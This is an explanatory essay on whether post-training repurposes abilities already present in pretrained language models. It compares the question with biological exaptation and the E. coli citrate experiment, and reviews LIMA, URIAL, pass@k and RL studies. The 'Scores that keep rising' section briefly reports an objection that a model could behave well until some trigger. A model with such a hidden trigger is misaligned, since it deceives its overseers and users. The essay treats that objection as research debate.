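# Does post-training repurpose abilities that language models already have?

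## The claim, and what biologists mean by co-option

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to continue text, and later stages of training turn it into an assistant that answers questions or works through mathematics problems. Many researchers think the later stages add little ability and mostly put to use what the first stage formed. This resembles what evolutionary biologists call co-option, or exaptation, the use of an existing trait for a function it did not evolve to serve.

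### How developers train a language model

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. This process doesn't reward arithmetic or translation as such, but Nolfi (2023) argues in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* that such abilities arise because accurate prediction requires them. For example, to predict what a character in a story will say next, it helps to track what that character wants and knows.

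The result is a base model, which is awkward to use. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are also a common kind of text. One remedy is prompting, which doesn't change the weights. The user words the input so that the desired answer becomes a likely continuation, perhaps by putting a few solved examples before the new problem.

The other remedies change the model's weights. Some developers continue with mid-training, which is further training on selected data such as worked reasoning. Post-training comes next and takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts and answers. This is usually called instruction tuning when the examples show an assistant following instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses answers the model generates. A second network, trained on human judgements,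 predicts which answers people would prefer, and the algorithm makes those answers more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the predicted preference with a check that a program can run, such as whether the final number in a mathematics solution is right. The model can't be rewarded for a correct answer it never generates, which is one reason people suspect that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies abilities the model already has.

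Getting a model to show an ability that it already has, by prompting, sampling or training, goes by the name of elicitation.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis, and a broader version

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the claim its best-known wording in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their term for the later stages, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. A subdistribution of formats is, roughly, one of the many ways of writing found in the training text. The web contains forum quarrels, encyclopaedia entries and patient step-by-step answers, and on this view post-training selects the patient answers. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model,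 and Zhou and colleagues tested this with 1,000 examples.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that nobody had precisely defined the hypothesis's terms "knowledge" and "capabilities", so supporters and critics were often arguing about different things. Supporters cited small training sets, small changes to the weights, or prompts that worked without changing the weights. Critics took the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after very little training, and showed that on many tasks it does not.

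Vergara-Browne and colleagues fix this by measuring program length. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ, written C(T_δ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the same measure when the program can use a model with weights θ, whose own length isn't counted. The hypothesis is then that for many tasks of practical interest, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small when θ is a pretrained model. Prompts, files of training examples and weight changes all count as parts of programs, so their lengths can be compared in bits. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound on it. Using such bounds, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretraining made strong performance possible, though sometimes only with programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, and that post-training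 then reduced the length needed by several orders of magnitude.

This version is easier to test than the original, but it is a different claim. It does not cover style or format, and it does not define how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also drops the emphasis on style, but for different reasons. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours in the base model. He compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving aerodynamics and other systems. Those improvements can add more speed than the change of chassis did. For language models, he gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score on a set of evaluations rose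 from 35 to 48 between two versions, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

Lambert keeps the idea of latent potential but rejects the word "superficial". A few thousand examples can change how a model chats and raise its scores on a narrow set of chat benchmarks, without helping much on harder tasks. By contrast, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. Lambert counts this as eliciting behaviours latent in the pretraining data, but the change is too large to call superficial.

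Lambert's view is easier to defend than it may look, for two reasons. His "post-training" includes mid-training and the high-quality data that developers use near the end of pretraining, so some of the gains credited to elicitation may come from new material. He also grants that post-training can teach new skills, but adds that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that the pretraining data contained examples of it. That assumption is sensible for an engineer, but hard to refute as a scientific claim, since almost any skill has some precedent in a large enough body of text.

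### Exaptation

Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" in 1982. They worried that biologists were inferring a trait's origin from its current use. They defined an adaptation as a trait that natural selection built for its current function. An exaptation also has a current function, but either selection built it for a different one or it arose as a by-product without direct selection.

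Feathers are the standard example. They may have evolved first to regulate body temperature. The ancestors of birds later began to get some lift from them, which was an exaptive use. Selection then reshaped feathers for flight, and these later changes are secondary adaptations. Biologists had earlier called such cases "preadaptation", a term Gould and Vrba disliked because it suggests that flight was the goal from the start.

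Co-option therefore requires that a trait existed before its new use, had another function or none at that time, and later took on the new function.

These conditions can be hard to apply. A modern flight feather meets all of them, but it has been reshaped so much that it is just as fair to call it an adaptation for flight. Larson, Stephens and colleagues object more generally in *Exapting Exaptation* that every trait descends from earlier versions that at some point did something else, so every adaptation is also an exaptation and the term doesn't distinguish between traits. Most traits also face several selective pressures at once, and these shift gradually, so there is often no clear moment when one function replaces another.

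Larson and colleagues would reserve the word for deliberate changes of function, such as using radar's microwaves to heat food. Taken literally, their proposal excludes feathers but includes post-training, since developers reassign a model's abilities on purpose. Few people who make the comparison with biology use the word in that sense. It seems better to treat co-option as a matter of degree, and to ask how much of the working trait was in place before the new use began.

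### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

One case lets biologists answer that question almost mutation by mutation. In 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day the researchers moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, and every 500 generations they froze samples that they could later revive. The medium contained a little glucose for food and about twelve times as much citrate. The citrate was there only because later laboratories had copied a 1950 recipe for a penicillin technique without altering it (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

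When oxygen is present, *E. coli* normally does not bring citrate into the cell, so it cannot live on citrate. It does have a gene for a suitable transporter, *citT*, which it uses when growing without oxygen. After about 31,000 generations, or fifteen years, cells in one of the twelve populations began to consume the citrate.

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) identified the mutation responsible. A duplication of 2,933 DNA letters put one copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a nearby gene, *rnk*. A promoter is the piece of DNA that controls when a cell reads a gene. Unlike the usual *citT* promoter, the *rnk* promoter is active when oxygen is present. When the researchers built the same arrangement into a strain that could not use citrate, the strain gained a weak ability to do so. They also collected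 13 descendants of a citrate-using strain that had themselves lost the ability, and all 13 had lost the duplication.

This case meets the three conditions very clearly. The transporter already existed, it worked during growth without oxygen, and a change in its regulation allowed it to be used when oxygen was present. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, had already called the episode "cooption".

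The new ability was weak at first. After its glucose ran out, the engineered strain took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, in an experiment that supplied fresh medium every 24 hours. Its advantage over its parent was 1%. The ability improved within about 2,000 generations. Blount and colleagues attributed the population boom that followed to extra copies of the rearranged segment, with up to nine in one strain. Leon and colleagues consider the decisive change to be a mutation that switched on another transporter gene, *dctA*, whose protein recovers the succinate that a cell releases in exchange for citrate.

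To find out why citrate use took fifteen years to evolve, Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from 270 frozen clones taken from different points in the population's history, in work first reported in 2008. Thirteen of the clones produced a total of 17 citrate users, and all thirteen dated from generation 20,000 or later. In the original ancestor, the mutation was too rare to measure, with an upper bound of 3.6 per ten trillion cells per generation. Blount and colleagues concluded that earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve. They called this step "potentiation", the promoter capture "actualization", and the later improvement "refinement".

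Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, disputed the need for long preparation. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as the only food, or with just a trace of something else, and left the cultures for weeks at a time. This produced 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some of them from Lenski's own ancestral strain. The mutations were of the same kind as in Lenski's population, with the first appearing within as few as 12 generations and refinement within 100. A strain without the *citT* gene produced no citrate-using mutants. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that such mutants were rare in Lenski's experiment because of its conditions, and that no new gene function had evolved.

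Leon and colleagues then explained most of the discrepancy. They inserted one switched-on copy of *citT* into strains from across the population's history and competed each against an otherwise equal strain without it. In the ancestor, the insertion seemed to increase fitness by about 1%, which is close to the smallest difference that such a competition can detect. It reduced fitness in 11 of 23 later strains, by more than 20% in five of them. By generation 29,000 it helped again, by about 2.4%. The early benefit was also too small to matter, because mutations that improved growth on glucose helped more and would have driven out a weak citrate user before it could improve. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* links the later change to cells that had adapted to feed on acetate released by their neighbours. These effects matter little in a flask where citrate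 is the only food.

The preparation therefore mattered under Lenski's conditions, but the ancestor was still only a few mutations away from eating citrate. Other metabolisms can have unused potential too. Aditya Barve and Andreas Wagner sampled metabolic networks by computer and found that networks able to live on glucose could often live on other carbon sources, in some cases as many as 44, though they had not been selected for that ability.

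### From bacteria to language models

Pretraining corresponds to the long history that gave *E. coli* its transporter and the rest of its metabolism. Prompting is like removing the oxygen, which switches *citT* on without changing the genome. A short round of supervised fine-tuning resembles the promoter capture, a small change that activates an existing gene in conditions where it used to be silent. Mid-training might count as potentiation. If the claim is right, reinforcement learning is mostly refinement.

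Van Hofwegen's experiment is a better model of post-training than Lenski's, because developers directly reward the behaviour they want. But fast success under direct selection meant that the ancestor had the main part, *citT*, and needed a few changes to use it, not that it could already eat citrate. The strain without *citT* showed that this part was necessary. The equivalent test for a language model would be to remove the supposed ability from the base model and see whether post-training still succeeds.

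The comparison is mostly informal. Lambert's analogy is to racing cars, not biology. Nolfi does compare language models with evolution, but he is discussing pretraining, where skills emerge as side effects of optimizing for something else, as they do in evolution. This makes it unclear whether the second condition is met. If a model can do arithmetic because arithmetic helped it predict the text of worked sums, one could fairly say that doing sums for a user is the old function with a new audience rather than a new function.

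Two differences between evolution and training limit the comparison further. The first is that developers choose training data with later uses in mind, whereas evolution has no foresight. *E. coli* did not evolve its transporter in order to eat citrate later in Lenski's laboratory. But if a developer adds worked solutions to the data because reinforcement learning will depend on them, the resulting ability was meant for that use from the start, so it would be wrong to call it "co-opted".

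The second concerns what happens to the old ability. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, note that evolution tends to conserve its core processes and change the regulation around them. In one fruit-fly experiment, altered regulation was enough to produce fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings. A neural network has no such separation. Training on a new task adjusts the weights that hold the old knowledge, and nothing in the new objective protects that knowledge. In the citrate case, the doubling left the bacterium with a spare copy of *citT* under its original control, whereas ordinary fine-tuning keeps no spare copy. However, Erden and Faltings are writing about neural networks in general, and only experiments can show how much damage a particular round of fine-tuning does. Prompts avoid the problem, and so do methods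 that freeze the original weights and train a small add-on.

### Three senses of "already there"

Much of the disagreement about post-training comes from the phrase "already there", which people use for at least three different situations.

In the most demanding sense, a base model already has an ability if it produces complete correct solutions, even if only rarely. For example, three of a thousand sampled answers to a mathematics problem may be right from beginning to end. This report calls this full-solution support. The number of samples must be feasible, because a model that gives every token some probability will eventually produce any answer. The ancestral *E. coli* had a similar problem, since a mutation too rare to measure is unlikely to appear in a reasonable time.

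A model may instead have only the component skills. It can carry out each step of a solution when asked for that step alone, but it never combines them. Training that gets it to do so uses existing skills, but the combination is new, and whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. The citrate eaters are a similar case, because their ancestor had a citrate transporter and could digest the citrate it brought in, but still could not grow on citrate when oxygen was present.

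In the weakest sense, the model represents the needed information internally but does not use it in its answers. A researcher might be able to recover the correct answer from the activity inside the network while the model writes a wrong one. The model then lacks the readout, the route from internal representation to output. Evidence for this sense has to come from inside the network, and it only weakly supports either of the other senses, because a model can encode a fact relevant to a problem and still lack the steps needed to solve it.

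## Evidence from prompts and small fine-tuning sets

If a base model already has an ability, a small intervention should bring it out. The smallest is a prompt, and the next smallest is fine-tuning on a small set of examples. Both can work surprisingly well, though how well depends on what one measures.

### Worked examples in a prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the classic demonstration in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. At the time, a prompt usually contained a few example problems with only their final answers, followed by the new problem. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the answer is 11. Wei and colleagues added the working: two cans of three make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. They called such written-out steps a chain of thought.

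Eight examples of this kind raised the score of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous record was 55%, held by a fine-tuned GPT-3 that used a second network to check its answers.

PaLM's weights were the same under both prompts, so the model must already have had most of the reading and arithmetic skill it used on the extra problems. The eight examples were probably too few to teach it the method on the spot, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" also gets models to write out their reasoning without any examples.

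The gain appeared only in large models. With the same prompt, PaLM's score fell from 4.9% to 4.1% at 8 billion weights but rose from 9.6% to 29.9% at 62 billion. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion weights, which looks too high given their own PaLM results. Small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Even the 62-billion-weight model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24 when asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The largest model converted feet to inches first and got 8.

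The same prompt does little when a model lacks the underlying abilities. This is a bit like Van Hofwegen's experiment, in which direct selection could not get bacteria without *citT* to eat citrate. The comparison between models is not a perfect control, because larger models may also be better at picking up a method from a prompt.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the written steps helped, using LaMDA, another Google model. It scored 6.5% with the usual prompt and 14.3% with chain-of-thought prompting. When the examples put the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%, so the reasoning did more than remind the model of relevant facts. When the examples had a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it scored 6.4%, so the extra tokens alone did not help. The model had to write each step and then build on it. It had the component skills, and the prompt got it to combine them.

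### LIMA

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 carefully collected examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. The fine-tuned model, LIMA, answered 300 new prompts. Crowd workers compared each answer with one from another model and picked the better one or called it a tie.

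Raters preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's in 57% of cases and judged LIMA's equal or better in the other 43%. LIMA's answer was equal or better in 58% of cases against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The raters also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

In experiments with a smaller LLaMA, a sixteen-fold increase in Stack Exchange examples left answer quality about the same, as rated by ChatGPT. Training on more varied prompts and better-written answers did improve quality.

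The most striking result is that a few dialogues greatly improved LIMA's replies in conversation. None of its 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, and 45.2% of its replies were rated excellent. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model, the share rose to 76.1%. They tested only ten conversations, so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, 30 dialogues can hardly contain everything a model needs to follow a conversation, so most of that ability probably came from pretraining.

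### URIAL

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) used no fine-tuning. Its method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token text before every question. The text contains general instructions and three example answers in a chatbot's style, with a friendly opening, a list of points and a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers to 1,000 varied instructions from 1 to 5.

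The base version of Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL. The official chat version, trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, averaged 4.67. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral-7B also beat its official tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44, but the base version of Llama-2-7B, a weaker model, did not. In one case the tuned Mistral denied that Facebook had changed its name, while the prompted base model correctly answered that it had. This may be an example of fine-tuning damaging knowledge the model already had.

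Later tests were less favorable to URIAL. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared more models on MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up. On the first questions, URIAL came close to the official tuned versions but matched them only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the follow-ups it did significantly worse, perhaps because its examples contain none.

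Lin and colleagues also examined which tokens tuning changes. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B write an answer. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

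This is good evidence about style, but weaker evidence about ability than it seems. The base model always continued text that the chat model had written, so it never had to produce the earlier part of the answer itself. In an answer of 200 tokens, 92.2% agreement still leaves about 16 tokens that the base model was unlikely to choose. These may all be pleasantries in a chat about dog breeds, but in a proof one of them might be the essential step. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need tuning.

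### Scores that keep rising

LIMA and URIAL both relied on judgements of which answers were better. A forum post titled *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* called LIMA's results "unusually bare (e.g. no benchmark tests)". It also argued that training on a small set of good answers cannot rule out bad behaviour, because a writer who behaves well only until some trigger could have produced the same answers. This second objection doesn't seem to count against the hypothesis, which doesn't imply that a model will behave safely. The lack of benchmarks is a more serious problem, because people (and models) comparing two answers may reward tone over correctness.

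Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that a language model used as a judge can prefer the answers of a less accurate model. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. On GSM8K, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. They then had GPT-4o judge which answers were better, using the prompt from the LIMA experiment. It preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. On questions that require combining two facts, however, it mostly preferred the more accurate model.

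Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples, from none up to 10,000 where the training set was large enough, for several models and four kinds of task. Scores followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each case. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 5, for example, the factor would be about 1.6. It can't go on forever, since no score exceeds 100%, but the scores had not levelled off after a few hundred examples, as the hypothesis seemed to predict. The trend also held on GSM1k, a newer test that the models are unlikely to have seen in pretraining.

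Improvements in style levelled off after 100 examples, by which point the models mostly wrote in the required format, but their reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

This refutes the idea that a few examples are enough for every task, but not the hypothesis itself. The later examples may have taught something new, or they may have made existing skills more reliable, as later mutations did for the first bacteria that evolved to eat citrate. Raghavendra and colleagues leave both possibilities open when they write that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

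Fine-tuning can clearly add facts to a model. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 on 100 news events from after its training data ended, and its accuracy on direct questions about them rose from 8% to 65%. It reached only 37% on questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news. A copy trained on multi-step questions without recent news before it was fine-tuned on the events reached 55%.

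### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that rising scores are compatible with the hypothesis once it includes a target score. Their measure of task complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is therefore tied to a particular score δ. Raising the target can never shorten the program needed to reach it, so some rise in score with more data is expected. The question is how high a score a short program can reach.

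To measure this, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write each method of adapting a model as a Python script, plus whatever the script needs. Standard software libraries count as part of the computer, so they add nothing to the length.

For a prompt, the script contains the text, compressed using the model itself. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Text that the model was already likely to produce therefore takes few bits.

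Fine-tuning data works in much the same way. The script contains compressed training examples, unpacks them one batch at a time, trains the model on them, and then uses it to answer the test questions.

The last option is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. The script contains the adapter's weights, normally at 16 bits each. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the smallest adapter of the usual kind has 8,192 weights, or about 131,000 bits, and a large model has many such matrices.

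Prompts mostly gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples in the middle range, and adapters among the longest.

Without any adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought one of them, Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. If this program is a prompt, as the shortest ones mostly are, the script takes up 3,704 bits and leaves about 650 for the compressed examples. A program of 151 kilobytes brought the score to 78.4%, about six points higher, and much longer programs didn't substantially improve on that.

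Before post-training, the smaller Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. After post-training, it gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes). Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried a copy of the model with random weights, which scored at most 1.1%. This shows that the programs were not solving the problems by themselves, but it is a crude version of deleting *citT*, since it removes everything the model learnt and not just one ability.

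All these lengths are only upper bounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also did not measure C(T_δ), the complexity of the task without a model, because that would mean finding the shortest program that solves word problems from scratch. They therefore can't say how many bits of the solution the model supplies.

One problem with the comparison before and after post-training is that post-training included the training data for GSM8K and for IFEval, the study's test of instruction following. A model already trained on a task's data will need less help with that task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect, and they ran two further tasks for that reason. Their "pretrained" models also come from before mid-training, which for Olmo3-7B meant another 150 billion tokens, so some of the effect attributed to post-training may come from mid-training.

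### What a short program can show

A short program shows that an ability is easy to reach from the pretrained weights, provided that the task is hard without them. Wei and colleagues also asked PaLM 540B to join the last letters of the words in a name, and chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy from 7.6% to nearly 100%. But a line of Python can do this without a language model, so in principle the prompt could have supplied the whole method. Nobody has a comparably short program that solves GSM8K without a language model, and the result with random weights suggests that none of the programs in the study could solve it without the pretrained weights.

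An ability that a short program can reach may also be hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, which for an adapter includes training on the full dataset. Similarly, the mutation that let *E. coli* eat citrate in Lenski's laboratory takes very few bits to describe, but it was slow to appear.

Short programs are much less informative about whether post-training adds ability. The best program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried brought the pretrained version of SmolLM3, the smallest model in the study, to 58.4% on GSM8K, compared with 82.8% after post-training. That program was about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights, so it is hard to describe it as surfacing what was already there. The remaining difference might mean that a better program exists, or that post-training taught the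 model something.

The drop in program length after post-training can't show whether the model already had an ability, because the drop would also happen if the ability were new. If SmolLM3 had learnt an entirely new skill from its 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data, it would afterwards need only a short program to use it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a related measure for fine-tuning, meant to help distinguish drawing out a latent capability from teaching a new one. For now, the more direct approach is to sample many answers from the base model and check whether the solutions are already among them.

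## Evidence from reinforcement learning

### Counting rare successes

The usual measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem in 2% of samples, its pass@1 on that problem is 2% and its pass@128 is about 92%. In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. Researchers then average the estimates over all the problems in a test.

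Allowing more attempts per problem (a larger k) can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, while a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. At k = 1, the trained model leads by 60% to 2%. At k = 128, it still solves 60%, but the base model solves about 92%. So if reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more reliable, the base model should catch up as k grows. If it adds new solutions, the trained model should stay ahead at any k that researchers can practically test.

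### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, along with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The problems ranged from grade-school word problems to competition problems, with up to 1,024 samples for each.

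The trained models did better with few samples per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of samples and usually overtook them. On Minerva, one of the mathematics tests, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples per problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

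A model could guess an AIME answer by luck, since every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, they first removed problems that seemed easy to guess. The base model then had at least one valid solution for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one they couldn't decide. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, showed the same pattern.

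The evidence that base models catch up with trained ones is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on held-out competition problems, pass@256 was 69.1% for the base model and between 67.0% and 69.7% for the trained models. On another test, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model. Longer training reduced pass@256 more. After 450 steps of one algorithm, pass@1 on the held-out problems had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%.

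Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning, gave a different result. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. The claim that post-training adds little ability therefore doesn't hold for all post-training, because distillation brings in solutions from another model.

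Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models, which all already wrote out long reasoning. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the token limit more often, being correct more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight tries. After subtracting the same quantity with the two models swapped, the third part added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. That is small, given that eight failures are a lenient standard for calling a problem newly solved. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang drew more samples or read the solutions.

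With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, most of the change in score came from models finishing more of their answers. Yang took the problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens and gave the starting models 64,000 tokens to solve them. The starting models scored 80%, compared with 68% for the trained models at 4,000. However, most of these starting models had already learnt from a stronger model's reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about base models that have had only pretraining.

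*AuXSpec* (2026) describes an exception, a 27-billion-weight model that writes formal specifications for programs. After 256 samples, the version trained with reinforcement learning had solved 96.3% of about 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned version it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting version did not, and missed one that the starting version solved. The gap shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 samples, so the starting version would probably solve some of those 33 problems with more samples.

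### The reweighting argument

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, offer a theoretical reason why base models should catch up. RLHF usually rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Training then tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution is

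π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.2, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A model that was right 2% of the time would then be right about 75% of the time. But an answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward, and Lv and colleagues conclude that RLHF does not fundamentally extend what the base model can do.

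The weak point is the definition of capacity, under which a model can answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero. Almost no string has a probability of exactly zero, so by this definition even a model with random weights can solve nearly every problem.

The formula also sets no useful limit on improvement. With β at 0.02, the factor is e⁵⁰, which would turn a one-in-a-trillion answer into a near certainty. Real training couldn't do this because the model would have to sample that answer first. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all of them fail, none beats the average, so none is made more likely. In practice, improvement depends on whether the model ever samples a correct answer during training and earns the reward.

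The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a reward on one problem changes the answers to others. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) shows how this can hurt. In Liu's model, all problems share a fixed set of solution strategies, and training raises the probability of those with the best average success. The probabilities must add up to 1, so other strategies become rarer. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in average pass@1 makes the model less likely to solve some problem. If the hardest problems also depend on strategies that do worse than average, the base model must have a higher pass@k than the trained model when k is large.

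Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", partly by assuming that the set of strategies never grows. Shared weights could also help the model solve harder problems, if it learned a useful strategy by practicing on easier ones.

### Models with a known past

It is hard to test whether post-training repurposes existing abilities in ordinary language models, because nobody knows exactly what their pretraining taught them. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on artificial problems.

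Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million weights on generated word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. On problems of these lengths, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not. The base model already solved almost all of them within 128 tries, so pass@128 had little room to rise.

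On longer problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. Training worked best on problems just beyond the familiar range, with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model still solved occasionally. Training on these also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, with the same arithmetic. When that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. When it made up 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations, although pretraining had included only two-operation problems in that setting.

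Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could check what kind of step a model used. Their problems are built from rewriting rules, such as one that allows the string "dff" to contract to "b". They pretrained the model on chains in which each step applied a single rule, either expanding or contracting the string. In the later task, the model had to contract a long string to one symbol, and it was rewarded only for a correctly formatted answer that ended in the right symbol.

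Answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few for the ordinary step-by-step solution to harder problems. On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 tries, though training had included only the three easier levels.

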